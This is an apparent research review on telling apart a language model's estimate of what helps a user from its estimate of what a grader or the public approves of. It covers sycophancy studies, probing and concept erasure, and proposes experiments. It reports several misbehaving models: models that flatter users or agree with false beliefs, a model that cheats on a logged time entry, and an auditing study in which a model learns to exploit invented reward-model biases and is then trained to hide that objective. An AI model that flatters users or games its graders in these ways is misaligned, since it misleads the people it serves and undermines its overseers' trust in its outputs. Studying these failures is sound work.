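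*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor, such as shoving someone in a hallway, to critical, such as a beating that breaks bones. The culprit could be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each of the 1,296 prompts ended with one of three questions.

| Question | Average share of answers in favour of reporting |
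|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Above 0.9 |
| Do people report it? | About 0.5 |
| Do you report it? | Above 0.9 |

In one case, the culprit was the witness's best friend, who had burgled a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him would be right but that people wouldn't do it, out of loyalty. The models' predictions of what people do depended heavily on how close the witness was to the culprit, while their judgments of what is right and their own stated decisions changed much less. So the models' decisions don't simply copy what they expect people to do.

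But predicting what people would do is different from predicting what they would approve of. Most people approve of flossing every day but don't do it. Similarly, a prediction that few people would report a brother leaves open whether they would admire the honesty of someone who did or be appalled by her disloyalty. The researchers didn't ask about this. They also describe their first question, "Is it right?", as a measure of which behaviour is socially approved, so the answers to it could themselves be predictions of approval. The table shows a gap between a norm and people's predicted conduct, but that norm could be either what is right or what people would approve of.

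The paper's check against human judgment is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Four people labelled 80 of the scenarios, and their labels closely matched the models' predictions of what people would do (rank correlation above 0.90). However, according to the paper, they judged whether someone *should* report the crime. If so, the check compared predicted conduct with what people actually approve of, and ordinary people may be more willing to excuse silence about a relative than the models' verdicts suggest.

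The third question also measures only what a model writes about itself. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares a model's judgment of a person in a scenario with its action when it plays that person. In one scenario, the person could honestly enter 38 minutes or dishonestly adjust some hours and enter 29. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, consistently judged the honest entry to be right but made the dishonest one in 20 of 32 runs. When the researchers replaced the sentences about a bonus, a job and a log file with mundane ones, it no longer cheated in most runs.

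### A model's own verdict and the verdict it expects from others

A more direct test would be to ask a model both whether an act is wrong and whether most people would call it wrong. No published study seems to have done this for moral verdicts.

We would need to ask a model both whether an act is good and whether people would approve of it. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) makes a similar point about asking who is likely to be chosen for something and who should be chosen. A model that treats demographic groups equally when asked who should be chosen may be reasoning about fairness because the question calls for it, or it may answer every question that way. We can only tell by also asking who is likely to be chosen. Similarly, if a model condemns the praise for the doomed shop, we can't tell whether it is giving its own verdict or the public's until we ask for both.

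The closest existing study concerns common sense. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, showed 35 models 4,407 statements and asked whether they agreed with each one and whether most other people would. On average, the two answers differed about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. (Twelve of the 21 people who rated it did.)

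The models could also mispredict other people's opinions. GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability to agreeing that running a country requires experience, but only 40% to other people agreeing, when 86% of people agreed.

The 10% figure doesn't mean that models usually lack a separate estimate of popular opinion. More than a third of the statements were factual, like "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church". An accurate model and the public should both accept those. The informative cases would be statements the public is wrong about, and it isn't clear that the public is wrong about the aphorisms. A model that rejects the one about showing up may just be interpreting it more literally than people do.

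#### How accurate are the predictions?

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predict the average rating of everyday behaviour with smaller errors than individual people make. Predictions of how people will react to a violation are less reliable. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people what observers would do and should do about 450 violations of social norms, such as taking credit for a coworker's work. People expected family and close friends to do nothing 22% of the time, acquaintances 38% and strangers 60%.

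The six models that Rai and colleagues tested predicted much more punishment than this. Open models greatly overpredicted gossip among acquaintances. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, models tended to switch from gossip to confronting the person, while people still preferred restraint.

A model's errors in predicting approval matter to anyone trying to rule out approval as an explanation. For example, a model might predict outrage at a harmless breach of manners that few people would mind. A direction that gives the breach a low score would then disagree with people's actual ratings, so a researcher who controls only for those ratings might conclude that the direction tracks something other than approval. But it could still match the model's mistaken prediction perfectly.

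*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared GPT models' verdicts on moral dilemmas with people's. The share of "acceptable" verdicts differed by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points on the dilemmas that divided people most evenly. The models may have reached their own verdicts or misjudged what people think.

### Pleasing people without estimating what they like

Behaviour that pleases people doesn't have to come from an estimate of what will please them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training on human feedback. It changes the probability of each answer according to the answer's reward:

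new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the base model praises the man's plan 20% of the time and warns him 80% of the time, and the reward for praise is one point higher.

| β | Share of answers that praise the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 83% |

This calculation doesn't require the model to estimate how the man will react. Training could simply make the model praise business plans more often, as a habit.

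Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when, among the base model's answers to prompts that express such beliefs, agreeing tends to go with a larger value of exp(β × reward). For weak training (small β), this roughly means that agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the base model never agrees with such beliefs, training has no agreement to amplify.

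Whether real feedback favours agreement with the user depends on who gives it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons between pairs of answers. People preferred the answer that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was +23.4 points among users of a public website and −2.3 among annotators recruited across five countries.

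Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often, on average, when a profile of the user came just before the query. A fixed habit of agreeing can't easily explain this increase, and the models seem to have used information about the particular user. But an earlier conversation with a different person also increased inappropriate agreement, so at least part of the effect doesn't come from estimating what this user wants to hear.

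### A model taught the tastes of a judge

Researchers can distinguish a habit from an estimate of what a judge likes by changing what the model has learned about the judge and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They invented 52 biases and attributed them to reward models. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

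Researchers first trained a model on fictional articles, memos and abstracts that described 52 biases as errors in reward models. Then they rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also became much more likely to exploit the other five, which this second stage had never rewarded. For instance, it began to end poems with a verse about the poem itself. Models that skipped the fictional documents exploited those five biases much less, so the behaviour depended on what the documents said about reward models.

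Another test introduced new biases in the prompt. The model was given several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like blocks of code. A user then asked about a different article, on solar panels, and the model put part of its answer in a pointless code block. As a control, Marks and colleagues used articles that attributed biases to other judges, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers:

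score = rate of exploiting reward models' biases − rate of exploiting other judges' biases

The score was close to zero before the model was trained with rewards and rose during that training. The model followed the preferences of reward models more than those of other judges, so it hadn't just become more suggestible. Marks and colleagues define sycophancy towards any judge as acting in the way the model represents that judge as preferring. Here the judge is a reward model, but it could be the user or people in general.

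This is the clearest evidence that a model can represent what a judge likes separately from what is good, and act on it. The model had learned that the scores were mistakes, so it could add chocolate to a dish without representing it as an improvement. The setting is artificial, though, because the training documents stated the biases outright. An ordinary model would have to infer its raters' tastes from scattered evidence.

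#### Features connected to the reward model

Marks and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model that were highly active on the fictional documents about reward models. One of these was also active when the model added a verse about the poem it had just written. Across 100 ordinary requests, two of the features were active on 96% and 91% of the markers that open the assistant's turn.

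At that marker, the model hasn't written any of its answer, so the activity there can't be an estimate of how highly a reward model will score that particular answer. It may represent whose preferences matter in general, or it may just be part of how the model represents the assistant after this training.

The causal evidence is also mixed. Steering with the features greatly changed how likely the model was to write text that exploited a bias. For some biases, though, strengthening the feature made such text *less* likely, and Marks and colleagues didn't know why.

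Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, using preferred and rejected answers instead of reinforcement learning. Their model also exploited biases they had held out of this training. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the documents that had taught the model about these biases.

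These behaviours have little in common except that reward models supposedly like them, so the link is suggestive. But in the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. That could explain the populations and decimals, although the films and the voting are harder to explain this way.

Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to conceal its objective, it sometimes described these habits openly. In one conversation it wrote that the reward models' biases don't reflect what people prefer. So it could distinguish, at least in words, between what a grader approves of and what people in general approve of.

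### Reading learned feedback from activations

Researchers have also tried to use a model's activations to work out what feedback it was trained on. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Luke Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) trained three small models to continue film reviews. The reward depended on a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4 for sentiment.

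The probe's labels came from the models themselves. The researchers took a sentence such as "That movie was okay", replaced "okay" with a pleasant or unpleasant word, and measured how far the activations moved:

label for "great" = distance between x(great) and x(okay)

label for "awful" = −distance between x(awful) and x(okay)

They then fitted a probe to predict these labels and compared its predictions with the ratings on the list. If the models had learned the ratings accurately and the distances reflected this, the predictions and ratings should have ranked the words similarly. In the best of the three models, the rank correlation was only 0.093, so about 55% of word pairs were in the right order. The correlations for the other two models weren't statistically significant. The predictions did have the right sign for 76–92% of words, depending on the model and the kind of word.

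Probes did far better when they only had to separate favoured text from disfavoured text. Luke Marks and colleagues trained four models on feedback that favoured helpful, harmless answers, and versions of the same models on feedback that favoured toxic ones. Their probes were at least 99.8% accurate in both cases.

A probe that only detected toxic text would do equally well in both cases, because the researchers swapped the labels between them, so the result does not establish that the probe read approval. Models can distinguish pleasant from unpleasant text without training on feedback, as the sentiment direction in GPT-2 shows. Removing features that another model had labelled relevant to the film-review task lowered the average reward in two of the three models, with the larger drop from 1.95 to 1.69, but removing a feature for enthusiastic film vocabulary would have the same effect.

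### Different ways of pleasing a user

Sycophancy covers several behaviours, which may not depend on the same representation. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreeing with a user's position from overrating the user's work. The answer that calls the doomed shop a brilliant idea is an example of overrating. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that praise, agreement with a user who is wrong, and agreement with a user who is right lie along distinct directions, and that steering can change each without disrupting the others. The results for praise are less well tested on realistic conversations, because existing benchmarks mostly cover agreement.

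Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked at possible motives. They put Gemma-2 in 948 situations involving social pressure and ran each one with four prompts, which described a character who agrees out of warmth, one who wants approval, one who fears conflict, and a neutral assistant. For each situation, they subtracted the activations under the neutral prompt from those under the other three to isolate the character's effect.

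From layer 14 onwards, linear probes distinguished the conditions perfectly. A classifier that saw only the written answers was right 57.8% of the time.

Perfect separation isn't surprising, since the prompts were different and a model presumably represents what its prompt contains. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the character descriptions and used only the situations to induce each motive. Probes were still 96.7% accurate, though they may have been detecting a feature of the situation, such as a threat of conflict. Probes trained in one setting were up to 81.7% accurate in the other after a correction for an overall shift in activations, so something about the motives seems to be common to both.

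The neutral assistant was closest to the character who fears conflict, while the character who wants approval was separate from both. If this reflects the model's ordinary behaviour, its sycophancy may have more to do with expected disapproval than with expected praise. For example, the model might leave out the warning about the shop rather than call the plan brilliant. A researcher who used only flattering answers to search for predicted approval could therefore miss the relevant representation.

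Another possible explanation is that the conflict-avoiding prompt didn't change the model much, which would leave the activations close to neutral whatever the default assistant is like. A language model that judged the answers recognised the conflict-avoiding character only 18.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the approval-seeking one. Adding the main directions for conflict avoidance to a neutral run reproduced only 40% of that character's effect on behaviour, compared with 98% for approval-seeking.

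Removing the directions for a motive changed the model's output by less than 7%, so the model can produce these behaviours without them.

A direction for sycophancy also differs from an estimate of approval, because it tracks whether the model is trying to please the user, or about to do so, rather than what would please him. A model that warns the man while predicting that he will be furious has a clear estimate of his reaction but isn't being sycophantic.

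### Knowing that an answer is wrong

A model that pleases a user with a false answer may still represent the correct one. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) describes probes that read models' activations at the end of each sentence of their reasoning and predict the following quantity:

log [ P(correct answer) / P(user's wrong answer) ]

The score is positive when the model leans towards the correct answer and negative when it leans towards the user's answer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, activations revealed sycophancy about 15 percentage points better than the reasoning text did. This shows that the model's leaning can be read before it answers. But a model that the user had genuinely persuaded would also lean towards the wrong answer.

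Better evidence is that the model has separate directions for agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong. The model agrees in both cases, so the difference can't come from the agreement. The model still seems to represent some information about whether the user is right when it agrees. That information may not lie along an ordinary truth direction, since most of the truth probes that Ying and colleagues fitted missed sycophantic lies.

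For the man with the shop, the equivalent would be a model that praises his plan while its activations encode that the shop will close. In Lang and Forré's notation, such a model represents what will really happen (λ) and may also estimate the man's feedback (ε·R). But it could flatter him successfully without calculating the answer's value to him (λ·R).

The auditing study leaves the same gap. Chocolate in a lasagne is a mistake mainly because the people eating it won't like it, so a model that represents it as a mistake may be comparing a reward model's taste with the diners' taste. The invented bias against recommending doctors is a better test, because an untreated illness harms the patient whatever anyone thinks of the advice. A model that leaves out the recommendation might have any of these three representations:

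| Representation | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact | The symptoms suggest appendicitis |
| Predicted approval | A reward model will mark down advice to see a doctor |
| Value | Staying at home would be very bad for this patient |

The auditing study provides good evidence that a model can represent a reward model's preferences, and work on truth directions suggests that it can represent facts. A probe for "bad for this patient" could succeed by detecting only facts about the patient's symptoms. To find a separate representation of what is bad for the patient, researchers would have to change how much the outcome matters to the patient while keeping the symptoms and the reward model's preferences the same.

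## Experiments that could tell value from approval

Several tests could separate value from approval. One is to change how much an outcome matters to someone while keeping the facts and the judge's preferences the same. Researchers have already used most of the necessary techniques to study truth, sycophancy and refusal, but nobody seems to have combined them to study value and approval. A programme that did this would start by collecting suitable examples and end by comparing models before and after assistant training.

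### Examples on which value and approval disagree

A set of examples *crosses* two properties if it contains every combination of them about equally often, as the sentences about morality and grammar did. A set that crosses value and approval would need answers of all four kinds below.

| | People like the answer | People dislike the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **It leaves the user better off** | Explains how to claim a tax refund | Tells a driver with failing eyesight to stop driving |
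| **It leaves the user worse off** | Endorses a crash diet before a wedding | Rudely tells a patient to stop taking a medicine he needs |

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of helpful answers people like, helpful answers they dislike, unhelpful answers they like, and unhelpful answers they dislike. Whether people like an answer then gives no information about whether it helps, so a probe for approval would predict value no better than chance.

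The pleasing but harmful answers shouldn't all be flattery, or a probe could pick them out by their tone. Lang and Forré list reasons why feedback can miss what a rater cares about, and two of these reasons suggest neutral-sounding examples. Raters may not see everything that happened, as when a contract has a ruinous clause on a page they never open. They may also lack the skill to judge what they see, as when only a specialist would find the error in a mathematical proof. *Sycophantic Praise* suggests a third kind of example, because it measures whether praise is excessive given the quality of the work and the user's expected ability. The same sentence, "This is ready to send to publishers", may be good advice about one novel and bad advice about another.

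#### Labels for value

If a panel of raters decided which answers were good, the labels would record approval again. Researchers could instead base the labels on what happened to the person, using records or the person's own later report. For the man with the doomed shop, they would check his finances two years later and ask whether he was glad of the advice.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got better ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where users had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But where users had adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, and most users who had acted on such beliefs still held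 them. Asking users later how a conversation had turned out would therefore reveal the regretted message but not the false belief. Records of lost money or broken relationships might reveal both.

Some harms also take a long time to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that repeatedly discussing personal dilemmas with a sycophantic model changed how people approached their close relationships. Most people, given the choice, picked the sycophantic model because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. A rating at the end of a chat would not measure the effect on their friends and families.

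Luck also affects outcomes, so a well-planned shop can burn down and a reckless plan occasionally succeeds. Researchers should therefore label each plan by how such plans usually turn out, or use only cases where the text makes the outcome nearly certain.

The model also has to be able to predict the outcome. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance wouldn't count as sycophancy. Similarly, a researcher could ask the model whether the shop will attract enough customers and keep only the cases it gets right. The question should be about facts, because asking whether the plan is good for the man would select examples using the same judgment the experiment is meant to study.

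#### Labels for approval

Approval is easier to measure, but there are several kinds of it. The researcher would collect approval ratings from the user, other raters and a sample of the public before anyone knows the outcome. These labels should capture immediate reactions like those in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, where people rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than non-flattering ones.

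Scores from a reward model are easy to obtain, but they are not a reliable substitute for people's ratings. *Who's in Charge?* also generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and used a standard reward model to pick the best. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, although real users had favoured conversations that carried such risks. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed from the users' conversations. It would also help to ask the model under study to predict each group's approval, because a direction might match the model's mistaken prediction better than the actual ratings.

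### Partial correlation and measurement error

Real examples will rarely cross value and approval perfectly, so researchers will want to correct for the remaining overlap. The usual tool is the *partial correlation*. Let p be a probe's score, v the value label and a the approval label, and let r stand for the ordinary correlation between two of them. The correlation between p and v after accounting for a is:

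r(p,v | a) = [r(p,v) − r(p,a) × r(v,a)] / √( [1 − r(p,a)²] × [1 − r(v,a)²] )

Suppose a probe's output correlates at 0.80 with value and 0.78 with approval, and the two labels correlate at 0.90 with each other. The partial correlation with value, controlling for approval, is (0.80 − 0.78 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.78²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.098 / 0.273 = 0.36. The partial correlation with approval, controlling for value, is 0.23. The probe seems to track some of the variation in value that approval doesn't explain, and a little of the reverse.

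It may do neither, because the formula assumes that the approval label measures approval perfectly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, and they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, as it should. But controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33, which would look like evidence of a link between ice cream sales and drowning that heat doesn't explain.

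The same thing can happen with approval. The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variation that comes from the thing it is supposed to measure. If approval ratings have a reliability of 0.80, they correlate with true approval at √0.80 ≈ 0.894. Suppose a probe reads only true approval, and reads it perfectly, and that true approval correlates with value at 0.90.

| Pair | Correlation |
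|---|---|
| Probe and value | 0.90 |
| Probe and measured approval | 0.894 |
| Value and measured approval | 0.90 × 0.894 = 0.805 |

The partial correlation between the probe and value is then:

(0.90 − 0.894 × 0.805) / √( [1 − 0.80] × [1 − 0.648] ) = 0.18 / 0.265 = 0.68

A probe that carries information about value only through approval thus has a partial correlation almost twice that of the probe in the earlier example. Collecting more answers makes false positives more common, as Westfall and Yarkoni show, because the estimate converges on the wrong number.

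Even if a probe tracks each label after controlling for the other, both labels may measure one property, such as how nice an answer generally seems. The correlations of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.90 would arise if the value labels had a reliability of 0.92, the approval labels had a reliability of 0.88, and the probe correlated at 0.83 with that single property. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that researchers would wrongly infer two properties more than 65% of the time in a typical case of this kind, with reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and 300 observations.

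#### Three remedies

One remedy is to measure approval repeatedly. If the errors in different ratings are independent and one rating has reliability α, the average of k ratings has reliability:

kα / [1 + (k − 1)α]

The next table gives the spurious partial correlation with value for the probe that reads only approval. Each of the last three columns uses a different correlation between value and true approval.

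| Ratings per answer | Reliability | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |

When value and approval correlate at 0.90, even 25 ratings per answer leave a spurious correlation of 0.20. With crossed examples, shown in the last column, the spurious correlation is zero however poor the ratings are. Crossing the examples therefore works better than adding raters, though a researcher could do both.

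A *latent-variable model* treats true approval as a hidden quantity behind several imperfect ratings, and estimates the error in those ratings along with its other parameters. Westfall and Yarkoni applied such a model to data from 604 people who had taken two rival personality tests. Ordinary regression suggested that the two tests' versions of extraversion each predicted many behaviours independently of the other. With the latent-variable model, they found almost no such cases, as one would expect if both versions measure the same trait.

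If there is only one rating per answer, the researcher has to assume a reliability and see how much the result depends on it. For the probe with correlations of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.90, the correction divides each correlation that involves approval by the square root of the assumed reliability. (This treats the value labels as perfect.)

| Assumed reliability of the approval label | Partial correlation with value |
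|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.88 | About 0 |

A reliability of 0.88 would be very respectable for human ratings, so the original 0.36 is weak evidence that this probe tracks value.

### Erasing approval from the activations

*Concept erasure* removes approval from the activations. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It uses the theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a label if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the label, or equivalently, if every activation has zero covariance with the label.

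The formula is:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original activation removes the information a linear classifier could use to predict the label.

Take a toy model whose two activations are an estimate of value, v, and an estimate of approval, a. Both have an average of zero and the same spread, and they correlate at 0.90. Ordinary ablation of the approval direction would give (v, 0). A probe could still predict approval from that, because v correlates with it. Erasure gives:

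(v, a) → (v − 0.9a, 0)

The praise for the doomed shop, at (−2, 4), becomes (−5.6, 0). The remaining number is the answer's value relative to what one would expect from an equally welcome answer. If a probe still predicts value from this number, it is using something that approval doesn't account for linearly.

In this model, erasing approval also removes 81% of the variation in the value estimate, even though the two estimates are separate. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, a 2026 paper on a related method, similarly finds that erasing one concept often damages others that correlate with it. A large drop in a value probe's accuracy after erasure therefore doesn't show that the probe was reading approval. The more informative result is whether any accuracy remains. With crossed examples, v and a are uncorrelated, so erasing a leaves v unchanged.

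Random errors in the ratings are less of a problem for erasure than for partial correlation. Erasure depends only on the covariance between activations and ratings, and errors uncorrelated with the activations don't change that covariance, though they make it harder to estimate. If a model represented only approval, and did so along a single direction, erasing with noisy ratings would therefore still remove the whole signal. But erasing the user's approval may leave the public's approval in place, so a researcher would have to erase every kind of approval that might explain the result.

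The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept, and that even a linear score may rank examples better than chance after the averages match. Later layers could also recover the concept, so *LEACE* applies the method to every layer in turn. A newer variant, SPLINCE, erases one concept while preserving the covariance with another label. It would be a poor choice here because it would preserve whatever predicts the value labels, so it couldn't test whether erasure left any information about value.

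### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They fitted probes to activations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They then gave every distinct word a random label, the same wherever it appeared, and fitted probes to predict those labels. A probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

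| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear and neural network probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its accuracy from memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Training the probes on random labels is meant to detect memorising. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe, since the activations may already contain what the random task requires.

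Random labels are too easy a comparison for a probe meant to detect value, because a probe that detected approval would also beat them easily on any ordinary set of answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that targets a known confound. Its probes predicted whether copying activations from a given point in a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer. Earlier points worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

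One experiment would be to sort answers into groups with equal approval and shuffle the value labels within each group. A probe that relies on approval alone should do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Because of measurement error, two answers with the same measured approval can differ in true approval, so the experiment works best with many ratings per answer.

### Changing what the raters like

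The tests so far compare different answers. A stronger test would keep the answer the same and change who will judge it. Two studies have done part of this. Gilg and colleagues showed that the preference vector responds when a prompt changes the character's tastes, but they didn't change the rater. In the auditing study by Samuel Marks and others, a model adapted its behaviour when it was given new descriptions of reward models' tastes, but the researchers didn't check for a value estimate that stayed the same while its behaviour changed.

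In the full test, the model would read the same praise for the same man's plan, with a note about the person who will grade the answer. In one version the grader likes encouragement, and in the other the grader can't stand it. The details matter:

- The grader should be a stranger who never meets the man. If the man were the judge, a change in his tastes might change what is good for him.
- The note should describe the grader without instructing the model, and the model should play its usual assistant character in both versions.
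- In a further version, the same note should describe someone who will never see the answer. This checks whether merely mentioning a dislike of encouragement is enough to move the score.

The reverse test changes the consequences and keeps the grader the same. The shop fails in both versions, but in one the rich uncle covers the losses without the grader knowing. In the toy model, adding the uncle moves the praise from (−2, 4) to (3, 4), while switching to the other grader moves it from (−2, 4) to (−2, −3).

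| Direction | Change when the grader dislikes praise | Change when the uncle covers the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Value, (1, 0) | 0 | +5 |
| Approval, (0, 1) | −7 | 0 |
| Mixture, (0.6, 0.8) | −5.6 | +3 |

The mixture classified the ordinary answers perfectly, but this test would reveal it because it responds to both changes. A direction for the topic of small business should respond to neither.

These results would leave two other explanations open. A direction that doesn't change with the grader's views might still follow public opinion, so the test needs a version in which public opinion changes, such as a town where everybody admires people who open shops. A direction that responds to the uncle might represent "someone else will pay" rather than what is good for the man. To rule that out, a researcher could change the stakes in dissimilar ways. The man might be a millionaire, the savings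 might be tokens in a game, or he might already have accepted a better job that starts the week the shop closes. A direction that responds to all of these by about the right amount is more likely to be an estimate of how things will go for him overall.

### Steering and ablating each direction

In neuropsychology, a *double dissociation* occurs when damage to one part of the brain impairs speech but not face recognition, and damage to another part does the reverse. Either half alone is much weaker evidence that the two abilities are separate, because the impaired ability might be the harder one and fail first after any damage.

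The equivalent for a language model would ask two questions about the same answer, whether the man will like it and whether he will be better off for it. Steering along the approval direction should change only the model's reply to the first question, and steering along the value direction should change only its reply to the second. Half the questions should use reversed wording ("Will he be worse off?"), so that a direction that only makes the model more likely to say "yes" can't produce the same pattern. The researcher should also ask whether the shop will survive. If steering along the value direction makes the model predict that the shop will thrive, the direction may represent optimism about facts.

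Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, came fairly close to this design. They compared harmful and harmless requests, including some of each that the model refused and some that it accepted. Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the model refuse harmless requests. When they asked the model whether such a request could cause harm, steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer, but steering along the refusal direction generally didn't.

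This is only half of a double dissociation, since steering along the harmfulness direction changed both the judgment and the refusal. We would expect that if the model refuses requests because it represents them as harmful. Value and approval might be related in the same way. A model might estimate what is good for the man and use that estimate to predict how he will react. Steering the value estimate would then change both forecasts, even though the approval estimate could change alone.

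*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports the most complete double dissociation so far. In its examples, whether the user was right varied independently of whether the answer praised the user. The table gives the average effects of steering in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Direction | Change in its own behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user who is wrong | 16.6 points | 1.0 points |
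| Agreeing with a user who is right | 8.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Praising the user | 9.3 points | 0.4 points |

Ablation gave a similar pattern in later layers, where removing the directions for one behaviour reduced its detection to chance but left the others detectable. In early layers, the two kinds of agreement shared a direction, so looking only there would suggest that the model doesn't distinguish them. Steering was less selective on harder questions about popular misconceptions, but for the two kinds of agreement the intended effect was still 2.9 to 4.5 times the largest side effect.

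So the technique can separate two behaviours that look the same from outside. But the study crossed agreement with factual correctness, and did not distinguish deserved praise from excessive praise. Nobody seems to have run the experiment for value and approval.

To test the use claim, the researcher should have the model choose between praising and warning the man, and check whether intervening on each direction affects that choice. A change in the model's forecasts isn't enough to support the claim. Each intervention should use only the part of its direction that is perpendicular to the other, so that it doesn't also shift the model's activations along the other direction.

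#### When an intervention does nothing

A negative result is hard to interpret. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient cases that doctors had labelled as dangerous or harmless. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.98, yet the model flagged only 65 of the 144 dangerous cases. The most effective steering of that model corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 correct answers wrong. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder changed nothing. In a second model, built so that researchers could adjust named medical concepts, adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones.

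The model may not use the information that the probe reads, or it may use that information by a route that these interventions don't reach. The same two explanations will apply if steering along a value direction doesn't change the advice a model gives.

According to its subtitle, *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. A model that holds the same information along several directions can lose one without changing its behaviour. This may be why nearly all of Gemma's choices stayed the same when Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector. Researchers should therefore fit a new probe after each ablation. If the new probe can still detect value, unchanged behaviour doesn't show whether the model needs that information.

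### Models with planted rules

Any of these methods could fail without anyone noticing, because nobody knows how an ordinary model represents value. Planting a property in a model gives researchers a known answer to check a method against. The work on quirky models and the auditing study each did this for one property, and Gilg and colleagues tested their probe on characters with trained-in preferences. No published study seems to have planted a rule for value and a separate rule for approval in the same model.

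Setting the experiment in an invented world would keep the model's existing opinions from affecting the results. Suppose a researcher writes thousands of stories about a people called the Tarn, who give each other food. Food that grew underground makes them healthy, and other food makes them ill. They love blue food and dislike food of any other colour, whether it makes them healthy or ill. Half of the foods grow underground and half are blue. If 95% of the underground foods are blue and 95% of the others aren't, the two properties correlate at 0.90, as in the earlier calculations. The researcher would then train four models on different versions of the stories.

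| What the stories describe | What the method should find |
|---|---|
| Both the Tarn's health and their reactions | Separate directions for value and approval |
| Only their health | Value alone |
| Only their reactions | Approval alone |
| Only a single "gift score" that adds the two | A mixture |

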